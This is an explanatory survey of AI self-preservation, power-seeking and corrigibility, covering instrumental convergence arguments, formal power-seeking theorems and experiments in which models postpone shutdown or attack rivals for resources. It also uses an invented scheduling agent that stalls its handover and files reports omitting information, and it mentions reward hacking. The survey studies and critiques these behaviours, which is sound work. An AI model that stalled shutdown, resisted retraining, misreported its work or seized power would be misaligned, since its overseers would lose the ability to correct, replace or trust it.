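# Self-preservation, power-seeking and dependence on humans in AI systems

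## Survival drives, self-preserving behaviour, power and dependence

Self-preservation in an AI system is behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses its shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that capable systems would tend to preserve themselves and to gather resources and influence, because both help with almost any goal. More recently, researchers have recorded some of this behaviour in tests of language models, but they disagree about what causes it and how much it matters.

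Proposed responses also differ. Some would make AI systems need people for upkeep, for the systems' own well-being or for knowledge of what to aim at. Another would build agents that have no preference for continuing to run. It is far from obvious that a system that needs people would cooperate with them. Everyday language makes the question harder, because a phrase like "it wants to survive" describes both a behaviour and a motive.

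### Language models, agents and goals

A language model is a program that takes text and gives a probability for each word or word fragment (a "token") that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. To produce text, software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

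*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers build such a model in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict how books, news articles, computer code and forum threads continue. During post-training, developers adjust the model so that, in conversations between a user and an "Assistant", the Assistant's replies become more like the ones they prefer.

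In technical usage, an agent is usually software that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. A language model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools such as email, a calendar or a command line. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of investing, where a language model can describe a strategy and an agent can place the trades. Tools matter greatly for self-preservation because an agent with the right access can cancel the job that would switch it off, while a model that only writes text can at most produce text asking people not to.

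Much of the theory is older than language models and uses three mathematical terms. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, or "state". A reward function assigns a number to each state, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the agent gets more reward over time. Later reward usually counts for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A utility function describes an agent's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

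Reward and utility are easy to confuse. Reward is a signal that developers supply during training, while utility describes what the trained agent's choices aim at. An agent rewarded for one thing in training can end up aiming at another. A language model's policy is easy to describe, since it takes in text and outputs a token, but nobody has written down its utility function, and some philosophers doubt that the concept applies to such systems at all.

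### Defining the behaviour without the motive

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of situations in which an agent must decide something about itself, defines self-preservation by what an agent does, whatever its reason. This is practical because an observer can compare an agent's words with the log of its tool calls, but cannot check its motives this way.

Zhang and colleagues sort self-preserving behaviour into four forms. An agent may argue openly to stay in operation, delay the step that would remove it, act covertly (for instance, by filing a report that omits inconvenient information), or intervene directly by cancelling the shutdown. They exclude some conduct that looks similar, such as first checking the facts or trying a legitimate smaller fix, declining to take part in the scenario at all, and doing poor work across the whole task. Some boundaries are debatable.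 For example, the scheme classes handing a delegated decision back to the principal as delaying, although Zhang and colleagues grant that deferring can also be reasonable.

In an invented case, a company uses a scheduling agent to assign staff to shifts. The operations manager, its principal, tells it to hand the work to a newer system by exporting the rota and passing on the calendar credentials, and then to stop. The company will then delete the old agent. The agent agrees at once, but it spends the next two days re-sorting old entries and reporting that a few conflicts still need attention, and it never calls the transfer tool.

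If the tool works and the agent does its other jobs promptly, this delay is self-preserving behaviour. The log can show this much but not why the agent stalled, and there are at least four possible causes.

### Four causes of one stalled handover

The agent might have a survival drive, valuing its own continuation for its own sake. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) formalises this as an agent whose policy maximises E[Σ γᵗ · aliveₜ], where E is the expected value and aliveₜ is 1 if the agent is still running at step t and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for shifts or staff. On this account, the scheduling agent stalls because it will no longer exist after the handover.

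An agent has an instrumental reason to avoid replacement when staying in place serves another aim. Suppose training left the agent with a lasting aim of keeping every shift fully staffed, and the newer system gives more weight to overtime costs. The agent would then serve its aim by staying in place. The matching formula is the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ · rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t. Survival matters here only because an agent that has stopped collects no more reward.

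*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* treats an agent that values survival for its own sake as outwardly indistinguishable from one that values it only as a means to reward, and proposes looking at internal structure instead. That seems too pessimistic, because the two behave alike only where running longer brings in more reward. Where it doesn't, only the first agent still has a reason to stall.

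A wish to finish the task is a narrower reason still. Next week's rota is half done, and the agent has a strong learned tendency to complete whatever job it has. "Wish" here is shorthand for that tendency and implies no feeling. This is also an instrumental reason, with the current job as the goal, but it deserves separate treatment because the goal came from the principal and lapses when the job ends, so clearer instructions may be enough to deal with it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* gives this explanation in its title. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) report a small, clear instance in which the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed the shutdown on the ground that its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

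Lastly, the agent might be imitating a character. Its training text contains many people who try hard to keep their jobs and many fictional machines that resist being switched off. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model prompted with human-like dialogue will naturally play a human-like character with a survival instinct, even though there is nobody behind the character who fears anything. Marks and colleagues give an example from another kind of behaviour. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded any such goal.

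Imitation can still cause harm, because an agent that plays a desperate character and has access to a bank account can move real money. Imitation is also less separate from the first cause than it looks. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before post-training, and they say it is unclear how well the distinction between model and character holds up afterwards. If post-training gave a model a fixed character that resisted replacement in every setting, it would make little practical difference to the operations manager whether the model was acting out a survival drive or had one.

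What would tell the causes apart is a second handover, with one thing changed.

| Change to the case | Survival drive | Instrumental reason | Finishing the task | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager asks only after next week's rota is complete | Stalls | Stalls | Hands over | Stalls |
| The new system has proved that it serves the old agent's aim equally well | Stalls | Hands over | Hands over, if the new system will finish the rota | Stalls |
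| The company archives the old agent instead of deleting it | Stalls less, if it treats the archive as itself | Stalls | Stalls | Depends on the character |
| The same facts arrive as a dull migration ticket | Stalls | Stalls | Stalls | Hands over more often |

These expectations apply to pure cases, and a real agent may stall for two reasons at once. The third row is also difficult because "itself" has no settled meaning for software. Shanahan and colleagues list several things a character in this position might try to protect: the hardware, the running process that serves all users, the single conversation, or a saved state that someone could start again later. An archive would preserve only the last of these.

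The test in the fourth row is harder to carry out than it looks. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulated world that was running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent for its energy in 83.3% of trials with the default prompt, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the scene a game. (Every rate in that comparison is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, and GPT-4o is now an old model.) The drop could mean that the attacks were role-play, but a system with a real survival drive could also attack less after learning that nothing real was at stake. The word "game" changed the stakes as well as the style, so the result fits both explanations. A useful test has to keep the facts of the situation the same and change only how the prompt describes them.

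The manager could ask the agent why it stalled, and the answer would be useful but weak evidence. Biyani and colleagues labelled the reasons that agents gave for not stopping, and state that these labels do not establish the underlying motive.

The way researchers question a model can also produce the result they find. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) told models to write "superficial" thoughts for users to see and "true inner" thoughts that nobody would know of. Another model then judged whether a self-preservation instinct drove the decision. A model that follows those instructions is already writing a character with something to hide. The judge's definition of the instinct, a core drive to put the model's own existence first "at all costs", also builds one cause into the measurement.

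### Power, and staying in operation as a way of keeping it

Power here means the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has, and remarks that "options-seeking" might be less misleading than "power-seeking".

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) measures a state's power as the most reward per step that an agent starting there could collect from then on, averaged over randomly drawn reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in a single state gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such draws. The more states the agent can reach, the closer the average gets to 1.

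In models of this kind, an agent cannot leave the shutdown state. Once shut down, it has only one possible future instead of several, so staying in operation is a special case of keeping power. The measure of power depends on which goals are included in the average. For an agent rewarded only for being off, shutdown would be the state with the most power.

Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep power. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states where the agent can do more. By this definition, the scheduling agent seeks power when it holds on to its credentials, even though it gains nothing new.

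Much power-seeking is innocent, as when an agent requests a database login that its job requires. Carlsmith is concerned with power-seeking that designers did not intend and that arises from faults in an agent's objectives. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to town A but not town B. That is harmful, but it isn't power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into extra computers to plan the deliveries better, or if it resisted engineers who came to take away its control of the grid.

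Self-preserving behaviour and power-seeking overlap but are not the same. For example, an agent could quietly collect administrator rights for a week and still stop as soon as its principal told it to.

### Corrigibility and shutdown resistance

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, quotes the four-part definition that Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. A corrigible agent:

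- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

The stalling scheduler fails the first condition. If its promise to hand over was false when made, it also fails the second. Later formulations, including Thorstad's, focus on the first condition and add that the agent must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Without that requirement, a program that did nothing would pass.

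Shutdown resistance is narrower than a lack of corrigibility. It means failing to stop, or interfering with being stopped, after an authorised request. The definition specifies an authorised request because an agent that ignores a stop command that a stranger hid in a spreadsheet is behaving well. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave their agents a way to check the signature on each request.

### Three ways of needing people

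An AI system depends on people when it needs them for something, and what it needs them for makes a large difference.

The most familiar need is for upkeep and resources. The scheduling agent runs on servers that people power, repair and pay for. A system that aims to keep running therefore has a reason to maintain those services. It also has a reason to preserve the people who provide them, but only as long as nothing else can do the work.

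A system might instead need people for its well-being, meaning how well it is doing by some internal measure, such as an error signal that it acts to keep low. Whether the system feels anything is a separate question. For example, a scheduling system might have an error signal that rises whenever staff report exhausting shifts. It could have all the electricity it needs and still do badly if the staff were exhausted.

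The last need is to know what to aim at. Carlsmith mentions a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for AI systems that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, and that treat people's behaviour as evidence about them. A scheduler built this way would take the manager's request as evidence that the manager prefers the newer system. Because the old scheduler aims at whatever the manager prefers, it would have a reason to hand over.

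An AI system can depend on people for information about its goals without depending on them for power and maintenance, and vice versa. A system with its own power supply and repair robots might still have to learn its goals from people. One that rents every server it uses might be entirely certain of its goals, in which case needing the servers would give it no reason to listen to anyone about those goals.

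People's dependence on AI is a separate issue from AI's dependence on people. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes the risk that people delegate key decisions to AI systems and lose the ability to shape their own lives. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists risks to human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system works against oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions until oversight is no longer practical, even if no system resists it.

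Carlsmith lists making people more reliant on an AI system as one way the system could seek power. If nobody at the company remembers how to draw up a rota, the manager will find it hard to insist on the handover. The old agent will then have gained power over that decision, even if it still needs the company's electricity as much as before.

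## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to stay running

The scheduling agent may have stalled the handover for an instrumental reason, since it cannot keep shifts staffed once the company has deleted it. The same reasoning applies if the goal is chess, cancer research or paperclips, so some researchers expect capable agents to try to preserve themselves whatever their developers built them to do.

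### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in 2008 using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess games. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk transcript, Omohundro (2009) reasons that the robot will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it would then play no more chess, a very bad outcome by its own measure. For similar reasons, it will try to get more computing power and copy itself to other machines. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says a nine-year-old nephew can easily explain the logic to friends.

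Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) says he thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge like those people feel. He points out that nobody has a "drive" to fill in a tax return, although doing so helps people with very different aims stay out of trouble.

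Bostrom's general version has two parts. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few instrumental goals would nevertheless help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Applied to shutdown, the argument runs roughly as follows:

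1. A capable agent has a final goal that depends on future events, and it chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. For a wide range of goals and situations, the agent is more likely to succeed if it is still operating.
3. So it has an instrumental reason to stay in operation, even if it places no value on its own existence.
4. A capable agent is likely to notice this reason and act on it.
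5. Shutdown would end its operation, and in some situations the agent could prevent that.
6. So many capable agents will resist shutdown.

Omohundro uses an argument from economics to explain why an AI system would have a goal in this sense. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other people can make money from the inconsistency. A system able to improve itself would remove such flaws, and in the limit it would behave as if it were maximising a utility function. Bostrom is more cautious, noting that an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit it loses little by being somewhat inconsistent, and may save effort.

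The first premise is still a hypothesis for language models. A weaker premise would be enough for some purposes, because even a tendency to finish the current job gives an agent a reason to keep running until the job is done.

### How much staying on helps

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) defends the second premise by claiming that in nearly every future where a system's goal is achieved, the system is still running. This claim is too strong. If a scheduling system's goal is to keep a company's shifts staffed, for example, there are plenty of futures in which the shifts are staffed and that system is gone.

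Achieving a goal often requires some competent agent to keep pursuing it, but not necessarily the agent pursuing it now. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AI systems with the same goals, where the less capable one might destroy itself to let the other pursue them alone. Bostrom similarly notes that software can copy itself and move between machines, so preserving one particular running program need not matter much. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) partly answers this by arguing that an agent with copies will usually still protect itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of theirs.

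A little arithmetic makes the point clearer. Let p be the chance that the goal comes about if the agent stays on, q the chance if it shuts down, and r the chance that resistance works. Resisting then raises the chance of success by r(p − q). Let c be whatever resisting costs the agent by its own lights, in the same units. It resists if

r(p − q) > c.

Suppose the scheduling agent estimates a 0.95 probability that it would keep the shifts staffed, a 0.90 probability that the newer system would, and a 0.4 probability that stalling would work. By these estimates, stalling raises the probability that the shifts stay staffed by 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.90) = 0.02. If the company had no replacement and the shifts would otherwise go unfilled, q would be 0 and the gain would be 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38.

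In both cases the agent has a reason to resist, as the third premise implies, but in the first case almost any reason not to resist would outweigh it. Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning implies that many goals give an agent a reason to resist, but not how strong that reason is. Clark (2026) defends a version of the argument in *The Veto Variable* but concedes that knowing the direction of the effect without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

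### Wanting money without robbing a bank

The step from having a reason to acting on it is where the philosopher David Thorstad objects. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Bostrom's thesis runs together two claims, and arguments for catastrophe need a third that is much stronger:

- **Goal realisation:** some things, such as money or continued operation, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
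- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. Fewer people rob banks than want money, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world, which Thorstad says most people find rather unappealing.

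In the inequality above, these other values make c large. Thorstad makes the same point about shutdown, arguing that staying on can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together. Anyone predicting what an agent will do therefore needs to specify what else it values, how much, and how it settles conflicts. An agent that gives real weight to what people prefer would count a shutdown request as a reason to stop.

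Some agents, however, may have little to weigh against the gain from staying running. Omohundro observes that a utility function that counts only chess games gives no negative weight to murder. For a robot with that utility function, c includes only practical costs, such as wasted effort, and a gain of 0.02 could be enough to outweigh them. The robot doesn't need to hate the person who could switch it off. Clark likewise calls it a category error to assume that a dangerous agent must want to harm anyone, since it need only be competent, committed to its goal and exposed to people who could override it.

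This reply seems right, but it makes the conclusion depend on what capable agents turn out to value. Omohundro implicitly accepts this when he proposes including prosocial terms in utility functions and building legal and enforcement systems around the machines.

Clark doubts that good values would be enough. An agent whose goal is the welfare of a large population would not kill the people in it. But only a few of them can override the agent, and it might do more good by its own standards if those few were less inclined to do so. It could influence them, or make itself so useful that nobody would dare switch it off. Neither would have to reduce anyone's welfare as the goal defines it. Clark limits this argument to agents that have no doubts about their goal or their own competence. An agent that expects people to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep them able to do so.

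### Would dropping a goal be irrational?

Self-preserving behaviour includes resisting retraining, which protects the agent's goal rather than the agent itself. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls this preservation of current goals goal-content integrity and considers it in a sense more fundamental than survival.

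The argument works because an agent judges a proposed change by the goal it has now. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an agent devoted to making paperclips that wonders whether to devote itself to preserving ecosystems. Given its present goal, it should ask which choice leads to more paperclips.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt a desire to retaliate to deter attackers, or accept a partial change of goals to escape destruction. The second exception matters for oversight because developers could sometimes offer retraining as an alternative to deletion.

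In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable steps towards the ends one has, from ends-rationality, which is choosing those ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

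An example from the discussion of their paper is Ronya, whose goal on Monday is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she drops the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. No one offered her cake while she had the goal, and she no longer had it when she refused the slice, so on their view she was never irrational.

One critic replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue and needs two days to do it. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic argues that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is knowingly giving up something she needs to get one. Southan and colleagues had considered this kind of objection. They grant that it is normally irrational to arrange to lack the means to one's goal, but they make an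 exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the person then no longer has that goal to fail at. The critic answers that not taking the necessary means is itself irrational, whether or not anyone later counts as having failed.

The critic has the stronger argument for the kind of agent that engineers usually model. Another participant in the discussion expresses the difference in symbols, where V₀ is the agent's current values, Vₜ is its values at a later time t, and sₜ is the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximises E[Σ V₀(sₜ)] scores the whole future by its current values, so it has a reason to keep them. An agent that maximises E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)] scores each moment by the values it will have then, so it has no such reason to keep its current values and would even gain by switching to a goal that is trivial to satisfy.

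Whether trained systems resemble the first agent is an empirical question. Southan claims only that dropping a goal isn't instrumentally irrational. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually helps achieve it, and that an AI system might keep its goals for other reasons.

The same objection doesn't clearly apply to shutdown. An agent that has stopped running also has no goal to fail at, but shutdown takes away its ability to act, which is an ordinary means to its goal.

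### How much would be enough?

Bostrom argues that a very wide range of final goals would give a superintelligent agent a reason to gather resources without limit. Sharadin replies in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, so a reason to do something is always a reason to do it rather than something else.

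Sharadin gives the example of a man called Brett. For almost any goal Brett has, he is more likely to achieve it if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. This comparison, though it sounds alarming, is no reason to avoid Brett unless those are his only options.

Extreme resources are better than none for nearly any goal, but agents will seldom have to choose between the two. The danger depends on whether extreme resources are better than moderate ones, and often they aren't. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin suggests, half seriously, that a basic income for AI systems would remove much of the supposed danger.

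Bostrom had anticipated part of this in a footnote. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check its count again and again. Each check adds a little certainty, and a strict maximiser keeps checking as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. So finding a goal that moderate resources fully satisfy is harder than it looks. But he assumes that the agent gives up nothing it values for more resources. If c is above zero, the gain from another check soon falls below c.

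Sharadin's point has less force against shutdown resistance. When the operations manager tells the scheduling agent to stop, the agent's choice is between staying on and shutting down, which is the comparison the argument needs. That comparison doesn't settle what form the resistance would take. The agent could ask for another week or disable the off switch, and even if it has a reason to do either rather than stop, it may have a much stronger reason to ask. The case for some shutdown resistance is therefore better than the case for unlimited acquisition, which arguments for catastrophe mostly rely on.

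### Carlsmith's argument for disempowerment

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the best-known argument from power-seeking to catastrophe. In Thorstad's presentation it has six premises, all concerning the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents in the relevant ways.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
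4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. Such disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each premise an 80% probability would give the conclusion about 26%.

Shutdown resistance matters mainly for the fifth premise, where it answers the objection that people could turn a dangerous system off. As Thorstad notes, it doesn't show that a system would seek control over people. Whether a system would do so depends on the third and fourth premises, and therefore on how badly misaligned the systems would be.

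Some misalignment is nearly certain. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. A system would have to be much more misaligned to disempower people, for example by caring far too little whether they lose control, or by valuing some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else.

Carlsmith's supporters point to two ways training goes wrong. Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one case, an agent rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible put a bucket over its head. Or a goal that worked in training may work badly in new settings, as when an agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

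Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose it was superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The exchange is good evidence that a model can recognise a perverse reading of its instructions, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do, because the model had no tools and nothing at stake. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is correct, a system could also understand moral reasons perfectly without acting on them. Experiments are more informative when they give models tools and a task that conflicts with their instructions.

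Misaligned goals may also be hard to detect. Researchers still struggle to interpret the inner workings of large models, and a system that aimed to disempower people would have reason to hide that aim. A misaligned system can also behave well because doing so serves its goal. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi might promote human welfare as long as that was the best way to get more digits. It would stop cooperating once it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

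This weakens the inference from past good behaviour to good goals, but it is not evidence that the goals are bad, and it does not help us estimate how often they would be.

### The objection that machines did not evolve

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker are the best-known critics who think these fears project human nature onto machines. Animals that struggled to stay alive left more descendants than those that didn't, and people inherited traits such as a fear of death and an appetite for dominance. AI systems have no such ancestry, so these critics see no reason to expect such motives unless someone builds them in.

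Human Progress's *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* uses the example of the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts after learning that they plan to disconnect it. According to the article, the instrumental convergence thesis relies too heavily on an analogy with evolved organisms.

This is a good objection to the claim that AI systems will have a survival drive, and Bostrom agrees with it. He writes that an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things", including injury, predators and reproduction.

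The objection that AI systems have no evolved fear of death does not answer the argument from instrumental reasons. Omohundro's robot has no ancestors and no fear of death, but it stays on because it cannot play chess when it is off. A critic would have to show that a step in the argument fails, for instance because the agent has no lasting goal or because its other values outweigh the benefit of staying on.

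Human Progress also makes a point of this second kind, which doesn't depend on evolution. It argues that properly designed AI systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control. Suppose the scheduling agent's goal is to staff the shifts for as long as the manager wants it to. A genuine request to stop then ends the goal, and the agent gains nothing by stalling. The instrumental argument would fail for any system that really had such a goal, but "properly designed" assumes that developers know how to give it one.

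Evolution could also affect machines indirectly, since language models may imitate people, who evolved to fear death. If companies keep the systems that are hardest to replace, selection could also favour self-preserving behaviour that nobody intended.

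## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

The informal argument is that staying in operation serves a wide range of goals. Several researchers have tried to replace "a wide range" with a count or a probability. Their main critics accept the proofs but doubt that the goals in the models resemble the goals real systems will have.

### Power in a decision process

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent acting step by step. Their version has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. The agent can always observe its current state. Turner and colleagues leave the reward function open because they want to know what follows from the environment alone for agents with many different goals.

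For a reward function R, let V*_R(s, γ) be the largest expected sum of discounted rewards that any policy can collect from state s. The power of s is then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E averages over a probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the current state, over which the agent has no control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a sum over all future steps into an average per step. Without it, the sum would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

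Small differences in an agent's freedom can change its power under this formula. In the earlier example, power was 1/2 for an agent stuck in one state and 2/3 for an agent that could settle in the better of two. An agent that can stay in the first state, but must return to it after each visit to the second, has a power of about 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

It isn't true by definition that the best policy seeks power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one path leads to three end states and another to only two of them. The first path has a power of 3/4, against 2/3 for the second. Yet the first path is the best choice for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour unless the extra end state is the best one.

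### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and reach one of n other end states. It remains forever in whichever end state it reaches. It maximizes only its long-run average reward, so rewards before the end state don't matter.

If the rewards of the n + 1 end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is one of these states, so staying on is best with probability n/(n + 1). This is 1/2 for n = 1, 2/3 for n = 2 and 9/10 for n = 9.

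Turner and colleagues prove a result that doesn't require independent rewards. They take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. With n = 2 and rewards of 10, 5 and 0, there are six arrangements:

| Reward for shutdown | Reward for end state A | Reward for end state B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
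| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

The proof works by swapping rewards. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with end state A's gives a reward function that favours staying on. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. So among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutting down.

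The theorem relies on a symmetry in which the futures open to an agent that stays on include a copy of the single future open to one that shuts down, with only the names of the states changed. Many environments have this property. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, moving towards a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" state, while moving away leaves thousands of other futures open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

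The shutdown result covers where agents that maximise average reward end up, not how they get there. It guarantees only "at least half", however many end states there are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that more options mean a stronger tendency, which Turner and colleagues had left open. If n different swaps each turn a preference for shutdown into a preference for staying on, and their results never overlap, then at least n times as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. This gives the fraction n/(n + 1) again, without assuming that rewards are independent.

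### Agents that don't find the best policy

Real agents rarely find the best policy, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker property they call retargetability. They model a decision procedure as having an adjustable setting, such as the reward function developers use in training. The procedure is retargetable if rearranging the setting can change its choice from shutdown to staying on.

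The theorem covers some very simple procedures. One example reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. It has no goals, but five of the six numbers lead to survival. A procedure that always chooses death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The setting can also be an input to a whole training process. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores rooms full of traps and treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever reward each item carries, so changing the rewards can't retarget it to the other rooms. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably can be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

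But the result depends on what the setting rearranges. Suppose the player has five possible first moves, and all of them are fatal except climbing down the ladder. If the setting assigns values to final outcomes, most arrangements favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. If it assigns values directly to the five moves, four-fifths of arrangements favour a fatal move, so under the same theorem the player usually dies. Turner and Tadepalli regard the second case as less worrying and less useful in practice, which seems right for an agent that plans. To apply the result to a particular trained system, though, someone has to show that changing its training changes which outcomes it aims at.

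### Goals that fit the training data

Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, and call a goal training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible way to pursue it.

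In the paper's example, the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end were both training-compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then place an agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so a training-compatible goal can assign them any rewards. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but some of the other states are recurrent, so it can keep returning to them and collecting their rewards.

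Suppose a goal fits the training data and makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a recurrent state gives another goal that fits the data equally well. If the agent values the future enough, staying on is better than shutting down under this new goal. With n suitable recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data.

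The assumption that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once makes shutdown much less likely to be optimal. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only alternative to shutdown is one state where the agent can remain forever. Remaining there is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times that state's reward, so shutdown is optimal only if its reward is at least ten times as large. If the two rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability of this is 1/20. If the agent received the shutdown reward at every step, as in Turner's model, the probability would be 1/2.

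Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, describe an earlier design in which shutdown gives a reward of zero and every other reward is negative, so the optimal agent shuts down as soon as it can. Changing the sign of the rewards can therefore reverse the conclusion even if the number of options stays the same.

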